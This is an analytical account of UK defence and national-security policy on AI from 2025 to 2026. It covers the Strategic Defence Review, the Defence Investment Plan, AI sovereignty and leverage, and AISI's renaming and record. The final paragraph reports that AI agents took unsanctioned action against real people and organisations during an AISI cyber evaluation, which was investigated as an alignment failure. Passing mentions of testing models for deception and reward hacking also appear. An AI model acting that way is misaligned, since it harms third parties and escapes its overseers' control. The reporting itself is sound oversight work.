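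AGI is therefore one of the stated reasons for recommendation 5, but the recommendation could stand unchanged without it, because the forces need good networks to use the drones they are already buying.

None of the Strategic Defence Review's recommendations depends on AGI. Such a recommendation might have told Defence Intelligence to track how close foreign laboratories were to building AGI, or told the military headquarters to rehearse what Britain would do if a rival built it first. The Review does make this sort of recommendation about nuclear escalation. Its first recommendation asks for senior leaders and officials across government to learn about the subject and regularly test their understanding in wargames. The nearest equivalent for AI tells the new research organisation to scan for early scientific advances, in any field, that could shape defence in the long term.

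One explanation is that the reviewers had a more urgent problem. Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy on 23 June 2025 that the review was an effective strategy because it had "a central prioritising focus", which was to make the country and its forces ready for war. He added that a strategy without priorities is only a list of aspirations (*Oral evidence*, 2025). By that standard, leaving out a technology with no agreed arrival date is reasonable, but it is harder to reconcile with calling the technology's implications profound.

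Alternatively, the government may have dealt with AGI in secret. At the same hearing, the Conservative MP Sir Julian Lewis asked whether a classified version of the review existed. Ricketts replied that he would not be surprised by one or two classified annexes on nuclear issues, and that no government would announce where its main gaps were. He was speaking from outside government and did not mention AI, but his answer is still a reason not to treat the reviewers' published recommendations as a full account of officials' thinking on AGI.

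### A force with no end state

The reviewers, Robertson, Barrons and Hill, could fairly reply that they prepared for AGI in another way, by refusing to set a fixed design for the armed forces and a date for delivering it, as earlier defence reviews had done. They describe a force with "no end state", whose design and equipment must keep changing as threats and technology change. The ministry is to give the defence secretary a statement each year of what has changed in the design.

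This is a good argument. A planner who doesn't know whether AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2045 gains little by guessing, and a detailed AGI policy written in 2025 could have been obsolete by 2027. It may be wiser to build modern networks, require common technical standards so that new software can replace old, and learn to sign contracts in months. Those steps are useful whether AGI comes soon, late or never, and in that respect the argument resembles Clifford's asymmetric bet.

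The review's vision of constant innovation depends on the ministry changing much faster than it ever has. A member of the review team, in Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025), admitted that the sentence setting out this vision had been "easy enough" to write. The reviewers found that the ministry took an average of 6.5 years to award contracts for projects worth more than £20 million. At that speed, a project begun on the day the review was published would not have a contract until the end of 2031. The reviewers wanted to cut the time to two years for major equipment, one year for large upgrades and three months for commercial technology.

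Even if the ministry meets those targets, a programme can run for decades after the contract is signed. The Dreadnought submarines, which will carry Britain's nuclear missiles, are due to begin patrols in the early 2030s and to leave service from the mid-2050s. In recommendation 34, the Strategic Defence Review tells the government not to extend their lives and to start defining their replacement during this Parliament, which must end by 2029. Officials therefore have to begin deciding what Britain will need in the 2050s while, the Review says, the forecast time until AGI is getting shorter.

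AI could matter a great deal to that decision. The Navy's plan for the North Atlantic, which the reviewers support, includes AI-powered acoustic detection to help find Russian submarines. Better AI might one day help other countries find British submarines too, and a nuclear deterrent at sea relies on staying hidden. The reviewers do not connect the two subjects. A recommendation on advanced AI could have covered questions like this without predicting a date.

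The Strategic Defence Review ties a major purchase to future progress in AI only in the case of combat aircraft. It says that a crewed aircraft will remain at the heart of Britain's air power "until Artificial Intelligence and autonomy reach the necessary levels of capability and trust". It does not say what level would be enough or who would decide that AI had reached it. Jennings (2026) reported in *UK DIP 2026* that the government has committed £8.6 billion over four years to the Global Combat Air Programme, the fighter it is developing with Italy and Japan. Uncrewed aircraft are to fly alongside the new jet, so much of that work would remain useful if autonomy reached the necessary level early, but Britain would have spent a lot on accommodating a pilot it no longer needed.

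The Army has similar commitments, some of which it made long before the review. Janes, the defence publisher, reported that a ministry official told journalists in June 2026, "We're spending like crazy" on the Boxer, Ajax and Challenger 3 armoured vehicles. Engineers can fit new software and sensors to an old vehicle, and the Air Force expects to keep upgrading its Typhoon jets into the 2040s. But engineers cannot easily change how many people a vehicle needs or what it was built to survive. The reviewers' flexible design works fairly well for the AGI problem in software and cheap drones. The accuracy of the forecasts still matters for submarines, crewed jets and armoured vehicles, which take most of a generation to replace.

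### Frontier AI made abroad

Whenever more capable AI arrives, foreign companies will probably have built it. In a written answer to the Labour MP Chris Bloore, which George Allison reported for the UK Defence Journal, defence minister Luke Pollard said that the concentration of AI development in "a small number of overseas jurisdictions" made it harder to balance the capabilities Britain wanted with "the assurance and freedom of action we need". In other words, the armed forces might get the best model available and still be unable to check how it works, or to use it if the supplier or its government objected.

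Pollard proposed working with allies and industry and investing in British capability and skills, but he named no budget or target. His answer shows that the ministry was thinking about frontier AI as a strategic matter, which the reviewers had hardly done. But he was concerned with dependence on suppliers, and gave no view on how capable their models would become.

The ministry became much more specific in June 2026, when Healey and his most senior officials wrote to staff that AI capabilities were doubling every four months. They promised to make frontier models available at all levels of secrecy as soon as possible, and to work with the US government on British access to American ones. They also wanted to avoid depending on any one supplier. This would limit a single company's power over the ministry, but would do little to limit the US government's power if most of the leading suppliers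 are American.

Several other actions in the UK Government letter come close to filling gaps in the 2025 recommendations. The ministry would produce a regularly updated briefing on frontier AI, covering adversaries' capabilities and intentions, and would assess how AI changes the risks and opportunities of deterrence. With AISI, it would explore ways to quickly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task". It would also set out the future mix of its forces "under increased automation", which reopens the question of numbers that the reviewers had closed a year earlier.

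Healey and his colleagues did not mention AGI in the letter. Their new Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID) has four practical jobs: combining intelligence, understanding the electromagnetic environment, automating military planning and coordinating groups of uncrewed systems. Even so, the briefing would give ministers a regular chance to notice if AI was advancing faster than their plans assumed.

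### The Defence Investment Plan

Healey accepted all 62 recommendations in June 2025 but left most of the funding to a separate Defence Investment Plan, which he said the ministry would complete that autumn. Pollard later said it would appear by Christmas, according to Forces News' *Defence Investment Plan has been delayed*. In February 2026 he promised it "shortly" in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026). The National Audit Office's *Affordability of the MoD's investment plan* (2026) recorded that it was still unpublished in May. Ministers then promised it before the NATO summit, and an MP asked "which NATO summit and which Prime Minister?" in a debate of 10 June carried by Parallel Parliament (2026).

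The ministry published the plan on 30 June 2026, more than a year after the review. The delay was a poor start for a review whose central demand was innovation "at wartime pace". By then Dan Jarvis had replaced Healey as defence secretary and had been in the job for "just a couple of weeks", as he told the Commons in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan oral statement*.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) funds the reviewers' main AI proposals. The targeting web receives £1.8 billion, and uncrewed and autonomous systems more than £5 billion over four years. The uncrewed systems centre now exists, in Swindon. TF RAID, which the ministry identifies as the AI investment fund, shares £200 million with Project FRONTIER. This sum is less than a tenth of one per cent of the £298 billion the government plans to spend on defence over the same four years.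 Total AI spending is certainly larger, since the ministry also pays for AI within the targeting web, the new fighter and the Army's programmes, but the fund the reviewers wanted specifically to speed up adoption is small.

Jarvis wrote in his foreword that AI, autonomy and uncrewed systems "are no longer capabilities of the future". He argued for spending on them because they had matured. That argument is different from the reviewers' remark about AGI and much easier to defend to the Treasury.

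The plan also gives some financial backing to the idea of a force with no end state. The ministry assigned money to programmes only up to the financial year 2029/30 and left spending between 2030 and 2035 unallocated, so it could respond to new threats and "seize new opportunities as technology advances". This may be the most useful decision in the plan if AI changes as quickly as the June letter implied.

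A less flattering explanation is that ministers had not yet settled how to pay for defence after 2030, and left that to the next spending review. Airforce Technology pointed out that the government had earlier spoken of providing clarity for a decade but had delivered four years. Leaving money unallocated helps the government adapt to new technology only if the money is available. Even the first four years were not fully funded. In October 2026 Healey, by then chancellor, said that "reprioritization" in other departments would fill a £4.7 billion gap, according to Defense News' *UK's Healey says government will fill defense plan gap by 'reprioritizing'* (2026).

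The ministry must now report to Parliament each year on progress and on changes to the plan. The first report is due by July 2027, the year the targeting web is supposed to be working.

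## The National Security Strategy: AI as a capability Britain should partly own

The Strategic Defence Review said little about what Britain should do if the best AI models remain under foreign control. The government addressed this three weeks later in the National Security Strategy. The strategy argues that Britain cannot be fully independent in frontier AI, so it should hold a minimum capability of its own and be valuable enough to its allies to have some leverage with them.

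The UK Government built the strategy around three aims, or "pillars": security at home, strength abroad, and "increasing sovereign and asymmetric capabilities". AI belongs mainly to the last pillar, which is about reducing Britain's dependence on others and their ability to coerce it. A sovereign capability is, roughly, one that Britain can use without permission from another state or a foreign company. An asymmetric capability gives a country an edge that its rivals cannot easily copy or remove. (Clifford's "asymmetric bet" is a different idea.)

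Pat McFadden, the Cabinet Office minister who presented the strategy, told the Commons on 24 June 2025 that the government wanted "to embed national security in our artificial intelligence agenda". This suggests that he saw security as an addition to an existing AI agenda. He gave no date for advanced AI and did not mention AGI or loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can readily correct or stop them. He came closest to a forecast when he said that Britain was "on the threshold of something that has enormous possibilities".

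Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, complained in the same debate that the strategy closely resembled every other one he had seen in 15 years, although technology had changed war in Ukraine and the Middle East. McFadden replied by citing the Action Plan and a new supercomputer at Edinburgh. When another MP said they had heard very little about legal safeguards for AI, McFadden promised to protect civil liberties but did not name any safeguards.

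### The AI agenda on page 12

On page 12 of the strategy, the government promised to build a national security agenda for AI and other frontier technologies. The agenda covers building national capacity, speeding up adoption in key sectors, and understanding the security risks. Ministers gave more detail when the MP for Huntingdon asked about progress in autumn 2025.

On national capacity, *Artificial Intelligence*, by the junior technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2025), cited the twentyfold expansion of public compute and the Sovereign AI Unit. In a second answer that day, Narayan added the Edinburgh supercomputer, which would cost up to £750 million. Labour had shelved an earlier version of the project in its first summer in office.

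His most specific examples of adoption came from defence. His department was working with the Ministry of Defence on UK Defence Innovation, a new body meant to get inventions into military use faster, and on the investments of the National Security Strategic Investment Fund.

He cited research at AISI as a way to understand the risks. The following March, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) was asked about an AI security strategy, which Britain does not have. He said the government was preparing for emerging risks, including "the possibility of very rapid progress with transformative impacts". He described this as a possibility and gave no probability, but his statement comes closer to the idea of transformative AI than anything McFadden told the Commons.

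Most of this was not new. Narayan introduced his list as the programme in the government's response to the Action Plan, published five months before the Security Strategy. Asked a similar question about sovereign areas of strength, a business minister, McDougall (2025, *Industry*), cited the Industrial Strategy instead. The Security Strategy gave existing AI projects a security purpose, but it is hard to find one that began because of it.

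### A baseline, and leverage beyond it

The strategy's more original contribution is its position on how much AI Britain needs to control. According to techUK's summary, *National Security Strategy sets out new government spending commitments* (2025), full independence will not always be possible in technologies such as AI and quantum computing, so the government wants a baseline of sovereign capability and something beyond it.

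The baseline is the least that Britain must be able to do by itself, which depends on what "sovereign" means. If it means being able to use a technology without permission, Britain could meet the baseline with a foreign model, provided it had a copy running on its own computers and an irrevocable licence. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy cites a stricter definition from the defence trade press, under which a sovereign country can also "develop, sustain and control" the technology and its supply chains. No foreign model could meet that definition, and hardly any country could meet it for frontier AI. The Council on Geostrategy, a London think tank, told the committee that complete end-to-end sovereignty was close to impossible.

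In November 2025, Sir Anthony Finkelstein, a former chief scientific adviser for national security, suggested to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy a way to decide the minimum Britain needs. He would start from threats and work out what Britain would need to cope with each one, rather than start from a list of technologies and ask how much of each to own. He put "knowledge sovereignty" at the centre, meaning enough scientific understanding to be a smart customer, check supply chains and, if necessary, build a capability from scratch. This is much cheaper than owning an industry, but it depends on people, and Finkelstein said Britain did not know where its skills shortages were.

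Leverage, like deterrence, is meant to discourage allies from cutting Britain off in the first place. An ally must expect to lose more than it would gain from a break with Britain. For that, Britain must supply something the ally would struggle to replace, and the ally must believe Britain would withhold it. Finkelstein urged officials to think about holding "choke points", which he found security officials did more often than people in research policy.

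A country with little leverage needs a higher baseline, because others are more likely to cut it off. Ministers would therefore have to judge how reliable the United States is before deciding how much AI capability to own. The Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked McFadden whether the emphasis on independent capabilities was an admission that America under President Trump was no longer a reliable ally. McFadden replied that it was a "strong, reliable, deep and important ally", which is understandable diplomacy but doesn't help anyone decide how high the baseline should be.

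### Losing access to an American model

The danger of losing access to a foreign model is no longer purely theoretical. According to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), the US government has now shown that it can order powerful American models to be withdrawn from service. The university adds that frontier AI is becoming more important for both attacking and defending computer networks.

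Suppose a British electricity company uses an American model to look for flaws in its software and write fixes. The model runs on servers in the United States, and engineers reach it over the internet. During a trade dispute, the US government orders the developer to stop serving foreign customers. The company loses access that afternoon, while hackers who use other models carry on.

Without a baseline, the company goes back to searching for flaws by hand, if it still employs people who can. A baseline lets it switch to a substitute, most likely an open model, whose files anyone can download and run. Kendall (2026) observed in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* that powerful open models are rapidly following the frontier. But the switch requires that someone has tested the substitute for this kind of work and for hidden weaknesses, that there are enough chips in Britain to run it, and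 that the company has kept its data and procedures in a form another model can use. Except for the chips, these are mostly matters of skill and preparation, as Finkelstein's account would suggest.

The substitute would still be worse. Kendall said AI capabilities were doubling every four months, down from eight. If the open model was six months behind the withdrawn one, it would have about 35% of its capability on whatever scale she was using, compared with about 59% at the earlier rate. The six-month lag is an assumption, and such a scale is a poor guide to how many flaws a model would find. But the faster AI improves, the less protection Britain gets from a fallback that is a fixed number of months behind.

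Leverage might prevent the order or get Britain an exemption. British negotiators could point to AISI's tests of American models, or to intelligence cooperation. A threat to stop the tests would not be very credible, since Britain uses those models and would be hurting itself. Britain also does not fully control some of its other sources of leverage. Kendall named the chip designer Arm, whose processor designs are in almost every smartphone, among Britain's strengths, but the Japanese investor SoftBank bought Arm in 2016.

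In an intermediate arrangement, the American developer lets Britain run a copy of its model inside a British data centre. Washington could not switch that copy off by closing a connection, but it could stop the updates, and the copy would then fall behind newer models. Healey and his officials presumably had something like this in mind for the most secret networks when they promised in June 2026 to make frontier models available at every level of secrecy.

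Air Commodore Blythe Crawford, a retired RAF officer who now works for a defence start-up, called the general problem a "strategic veto". In evidence to the Joint Committee, he warned that partners could delay or refuse parts, software updates or permissions when Britain needed them, leaving it with equipment it could not use.

Britain already accepts this kind of dependence in its nuclear deterrent. The prime minister alone decides whether to use the weapons, but the United States maintains the Trident missiles every few years. If that maintenance stopped, Britain would probably have some time to look for an alternative. A company that relies on AI rented over the internet might have only a few hours if the provider cut off access. The time a country would have to adjust to losing a technology seems at least as useful as the technology's importance in deciding how much of it to own.

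### How this differs from national champions

Clifford and the government both wanted Britain to have more AI of its own. Clifford wanted national champions for the profits and influence they would bring, whereas in the Security Strategy the government was concerned with what Britain could still do if others stopped helping.

The electricity company shows that commercial success and national capability can differ widely. A small team of engineers who kept a tested open model ready on a public supercomputer would add to Britain's baseline without earning any money. A British start-up worth billions might add nothing if its product was a medical chatbot or ran entirely on American cloud servers. If a foreign firm bought the start-up, its shareholders would profit, but Britain might lose a sovereign capability. Ministers can intervene in such purchases under the National Security and Investment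 Act, but founders who expect this may find it harder to raise money.

Champions matter more for leverage, because a company whose product foreigners cannot easily replace gives its home country something to bargain with. Narayan combined the two ideas in his October answer about page 46 of the strategy and Britain's "asymmetric position" in sovereign AI. He wrote that the Sovereign AI Unit would help British businesses "become national champions in critical domains".

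Witnesses before the Joint Committee disagreed about how far the state should go in choosing those businesses. Sophia Gaston of King's College London wanted the state to intervene more and be willing to pick winners. Finkelstein thought market forces ultimately decide whether an advantage lasts, and that the state's job is to shape the conditions. Clifford's admiration for MITI puts him closer to Gaston.

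Sir Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist who appeared alongside Finkelstein, was not convinced that Britain needed a frontier model to rival the American ones. He told the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that the field was splitting into models of many sizes and specialities, and that very large models were only one branch of it. He suggested looking at other approaches in China and in Switzerland, where public universities had released an open model, Apertus, two months earlier. He also feared that Britain, in its eagerness for computing power, would give foreign companies access to its health records and other public data at far below their value. That would be a poor trade for a country seeking leverage, since the data may be among the few things it has that others cannot reproduce.

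### A strategy without a definition

In its March 2026 report on the strategy, the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy found that the government had no clear definition of a sovereign capability, had not said clearly enough which technologies it would prioritise, and lacked a detailed plan for developing them. Darren Jones, who had succeeded McFadden, confirmed to the committee that no agreed written definition existed. He said that sovereignty had to do with skills, capabilities and control over key infrastructure, and gave the upgrading of Whitehall's IT systems as one example. This description is broad enough to cover both office software and frontier AI, so it does little to help the government choose between them.

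Both professors had told the committee much the same. Finkelstein called the strategy's third pillar "fine as far as it goes, which is not that far". The Labour MP Liam Byrne read out the strategy's list of capabilities: nuclear weapons, submarines and cryptography, then aircraft, ships and munitions in which Britain needs varying degrees of autonomy, then industries such as steel, batteries and semiconductors. He asked whether private companies could act on such a list. Finkelstein thought the list inadequate and wanted much finer assessments, informed by intelligence on what competitors were doing. He had looked at China's published technology priorities and found them not very different from Britain's. If the priorities are that similar, any advantage for Britain has to come from more detailed analysis than its rivals have done.

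Shadbolt gave the most useful definition of sovereign capability in AI. He said a country has it when it can develop, own or host AI systems and can also understand, test and govern them. It should be able to find out whether a system is capable of deception, or has learned to collect its rewards in ways its designers did not intend. Ministers' accounts of sovereignty were mostly about foreign suppliers and governments, while Shadbolt's also covers the behaviour of the AI itself. Britain could therefore own a model outright and still lack sovereign capability in it, if it could not understand, test and govern the model.

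The committee recommended a written definition with different levels of sovereignty, a list of the technologies Britain wants to develop and to what level, and an order of priority. The government refused, saying in a reply that the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy published on 24 June 2026 that it needed "a flexible approach" instead of a strict definition. Ministers argued that a published list could go out of date and might show enemies where Britain was vulnerable. They said businesses could get the certainty they needed from the Industrial Strategy's eight priority sectors, the 17 sensitive areas in which ministers screen investments, and the forthcoming Defence Investment Plan.

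The point about vulnerabilities is a fair objection to publishing a detailed list, but ministers could still define three or four levels of sovereignty, from full national control to ordinary purchase abroad, without revealing which technology was at which level. They could keep the list secret and show it to the committee in private, as they offered to do with some progress reports. The need for flexibility doesn't rule out definitions either. Finkelstein also thought the work had to be continuous, because competitors keep moving, but he wanted a permanent team of analysts to do it.

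The substitutes are not very informative either. A company can learn from the 17 areas when ministers might block a foreign buyer, but not what the state wants to exist in Britain. Ministers also said the Defence Investment Plan would set out capability priorities for ten years, but its funding covered only four. The committee's chair had already written back to the government about its reply on 23 June.

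Other critics thought the lack of priorities was the main problem. RUSI found little detail in the strategy on what its difficult choices would mean in practice. In *UK national security advantage from disruptive technologies*, a paper for the same think tank, Hüsch and Buckley (2025) argued that Britain was trying to lead in too many areas for an economy of its size and should give up the ambition to be a global technology superpower. A Cambridge policy brief, ai@cam's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), blamed fragmentation and called for a single strategy linking research, industrial policy and procurement. These criticisms bear directly on leverage, because a country gets little of it from being fairly good at many things that its allies can find elsewhere.

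The committee also had trouble identifying the right minister to question. The technology department declined to send one to the inquiry. Yet on 5 June 2026 the department, then known as DSIT, told an MP that it played "a central role" in delivering the strategy (DSIT, 2026).

### Kendall's speech on control

Liz Kendall gave the fullest ministerial account of AI sovereignty in a speech at RUSI on 28 April 2026, a month after the committee's report. In some respects, the speech is a better answer to the report than the formal reply.

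Kendall said that AI sovereignty for Britain means "reducing over dependencies and increasing resilience" in key national priorities. She rejected self-sufficiency and said Britain would keep using the best technology available. To have real leverage, she said, it had to be "a keystone in the global tech architecture", meaning a partner that others could not do without. *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* (2026), a press release from her department, DSIT, described this as concentrating on a few things so crucial that nobody could cut Britain out. Kendall's position is the same as the Security Strategy's, stated more plainly and with more weight on leverage than on the baseline.

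Kendall was also far more definite than McFadden had been about the pace of AI. She said the future was coming "not in the next few decades but the next few years". She said that if the trend of doubling every four months continued, AI would by the end of 2027 complete in hours work that took software engineers weeks when she spoke. This is a conditional forecast, like Clifford's about 2029, but a minister made it herself and it is easier to check. The arithmetic is roughly right, since twenty months at that rate is five doublings, which would lengthen the tasks a model can complete 32-fold, from one working day to about six working weeks.

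She was worried about who controlled the technology as well as how fast it moved. She said five companies held 70% of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60% a year earlier. She proposed backing more British companies and working more closely with other "middle powers", naming Germany, France, Canada and Japan among Britain's partners. They could invest jointly in parts of the industry where they shared an advantage, and cooperate on AI security. That July, Britain, which chairs the international network of AI security institutes, would publish best practice on evaluating models.

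Working with middle powers is sensible insurance against losing an American model only if one of them has a replacement. Kendall did not propose a joint frontier model, and she insisted that none of this weakened the relationship with the United States. Jones had taken a similar position with the committee, rejecting the idea that Britain should "de-risk" that relationship. Ministers were a little franker in the government's June reply, where they wrote of moving away from overdependence on any one state.

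Kendall also rejected calls to pause AI development, including some from MPs, as "a double betrayal" of British talent and British interests. She argued that other countries would go on developing the technology and Britain would be at their mercy. This is a reasonable objection to Britain pausing alone, but it does not address an international pause, in which the other countries would stop too, and she did not discuss one.

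The main new commitment in the speech was an AI hardware plan, which Kendall promised to launch in June. She expected the world market for AI chips to reach a trillion dollars in the early 2030s, and a 5% share would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue. The state was putting £100 million into a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, half of it for a laboratory where start-ups could show that their chips worked. She argued that different AI tasks increasingly need different hardware, which gives newcomers a chance they would not have had a few years earlier.

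Chips are a good choice if the aim is leverage, because a few designers can become indispensable to a very large industry. They do less for the baseline, because British companies design AI chips but Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced ones. Britain could own an excellent design and be unable to produce it in a crisis. In her foreword to the UK Government's *UK AI Hardware Plan*, Kendall nevertheless described a "clear choice" between remaining dependent on technology that others control and building Britain's own capabilities and partnerships. The government had accepted in the Security Strategy a year earlier that Britain would have to do some of both.

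## From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute: what was changed

Shadbolt's definition of sovereign capability in AI includes the ability to test and understand a system, and AISI is mainly responsible for that work in Britain. Peter Kyle renamed the institute in February 2025, when it was fifteen months old. It had grown out of a taskforce that had also been renamed once.

### From taskforce to institute

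In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. Ministers wanted the taskforce to help Britain build and adopt them as well as make them safe, according to *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* (2023). Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge that summer. In September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its role, as they described it to Parliament, in evaluating risk at the frontier of AI.

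The government's AI taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. The institute had a narrower job than the taskforce. According to Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, it took over the research and testing, while the technology department kept the work of finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British capabilities.

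The institute's original mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI, as Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, put it in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023). Ministers had ChatGPT in mind, and compared its release to Sputnik in the foreword to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023).

The institute's remit was broad. At the launch, the government promised to explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing complete control of AI. eWeek quoted this passage when the name changed. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, listed four kinds of risk: misuse, effects on society, the safety and security of the systems themselves, and loss of control.

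### Kyle's announcement in Munich

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. In its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), the government said the name would reflect the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples were the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

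The government also had an economic reason, as it expected a "revitalised" institute to increase public confidence in AI, which would lead more people and businesses to use it and help the economy grow. Kyle made a similar argument in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* (2025). He rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but said Britain could have none of the benefits he expected from AI unless it mitigated the risks.

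The main organisational change was a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes that threaten British citizens. One of its first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Earlier that month the government had announced plans to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised to make such images.

The government also promised that AISI would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre. It is unclear how much of this was new, since ten days later Kyle described all three partnerships as existing work that the institute would continue.

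AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the press release. In a letter of 24 February to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said that his department was dealing with those matters in other ways. He mentioned the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on reducing bias and discrimination in AI, and an AI assurance programme meant to ensure that organisations adopt the technology responsibly.

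The letter to Onwurah contains two other points that the press release lacks. Kyle had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". (A closed model, unlike an open one, stays on its developer's computers.) Citing the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, he also wrote that harm might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, that nobody yet knew the full extent of those risks, and that Britain must not ignore them. So Kyle's explanation to Parliament included loss of control, which the government had left out of its list of examples in Munich.

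The government used the same press release to announce an agreement with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The new Sovereign AI Unit, rather than AISI, was responsible for the agreement, which was mostly about using AI. The two sides would share insights on how AI could improve public services and look for ways to use it in scientific research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped Claude could help government agencies, and said his company would also keep working with AISI to evaluate models. The government mentioned no money. It wanted similar agreements with other leading AI companies.

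Kyle and Hogarth both presented the change as consistent with the institute's existing work. "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," Kyle said in the press release. Hogarth said that "the Institute's focus from the start has been on security". In a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on". Elsewhere in the press release, however, the government called the announcement a "reset" and wrote that national security and protection from crime would become founding principles of its approach to AI "from today".

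### The record before and after

Most of the evidence for what happened next comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI) itself. *Updates on AISI's work* is a dated list of its work since early 2024, *Our Research Agenda* sets out its research plan from May 2025, and *About* describes its staff and funding as of June 2026. These cover only what AISI is willing to make public, and it withholds details of its work on "dual-use science", which includes the chemical and biological risks that Kyle named first.

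| | Before February 2025 | From February 2025 to late 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | To "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" | To give governments a scientific understanding of the risks, and to develop and test mitigations | Reworded |
| Published research plan | Approach to evaluations (February 2024), covering misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards | Research agenda (May 2025), covering six areas of risk, plus safeguards, control and alignment | Expanded |
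| Criminal misuse team | None | Announced in February 2025, with the Home Office | Added |
| Technical staff | About 24 (February 2024); more than 30 (May 2024) | More than 100 (June 2026) | Grew |
| Budget | £100m to start the taskforce (2023) | £66m a year (June 2026); £120m more announced in October 2026 | Increase announced; the 2023 sum is not comparable |
| Model evaluations | Tests before release, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 (late 2024) | Tests continue, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 (2026) | Kept and widened |
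| Research on bias | In the remit announced at the launch | Left to other parts of government | Dropped |
| Other research on society | Work on societal impacts; grants opened in October 2024 | Work on resilience, persuasion, elections and jobs | Kept and expanded |
| Alignment and loss of control | One of four original kinds of risk; research on safety arguments (2024) | Separate control and alignment programmes; Alignment Project with £27m for research (February 2026) | Expanded |
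| Parent department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Cabinet Office, from July 2026 | Moved |

Bias is the only subject that AISI clearly gave up, and no published figure shows that any part of its work shrank. But the institute's agenda and its description of itself do not break down its budget by research area, so money could have moved between areas without the table showing it.

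### Staff, money and leadership

The number of technical staff has more than quadrupled since early 2024. In February of that year, the AI Safety Institute reported that it had 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by December. In October 2026, Narayan (2026) put the number of technical experts at "over a hundred" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Neither count dates from February 2025, when the institute was renamed, so it's hard to tell how much of the growth came afterwards.

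The budget figures are harder to compare because the £100 million of 2023 was start-up money for a taskforce with a wider job, while the £66 million is for a single financial year. The extra £120 million that HM Treasury announced in October 2026 for testing, research and technical standards would be a large increase over any likely period. Spread over three years, for example, it would add £40 million a year, or about 60%. The budget figures also don't reflect AISI's priority access to the publicly funded supercomputers.

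Most of the research leaders stayed. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, joined as a research director in February 2024, and Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist by that October. Both were still there in June 2026, as were Hogarth and the chief technology officer, Jade Leung. Leung, who had previously led a governance team at OpenAI, then became vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

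The institute changed directors more often. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in June 2026. By November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

Responsibility for AISI also moved to the Cabinet Office after the break-up of the technology department, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). AISI's official page now describes the institute as part of the Cabinet Office.

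### Testing models

In early 2024, AISI began testing models before their release. In May it published its first results, which covered models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, how well they could act as agents, and whether their safeguards worked. In November and December, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

These subjects were already closely related to security, which supports Hogarth's account of the institute's focus. techUK (2024) listed societal impacts among the areas for testing before release, alongside misuse, autonomous systems and safeguards, but the first published results did not cover societal impacts.

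After the name change, AISI kept testing American models and published considerably more work on cyber-attacks. It also followed Kyle's instruction about where models come from. In July 2026 AISI and its American partner published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities, and AISI compared the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models. The two 2024 tests on its list that name a model were both of closed American models.

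Testing still depends on developers' cooperation, because AISI has no statutory power to demand a model. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The February 2025 agreement evidently did not guarantee access.

In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. The institute tightened the security of its testing environment and in October published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. It treated the incident as a failure of alignment and oversight, as well as a problem with its own security.

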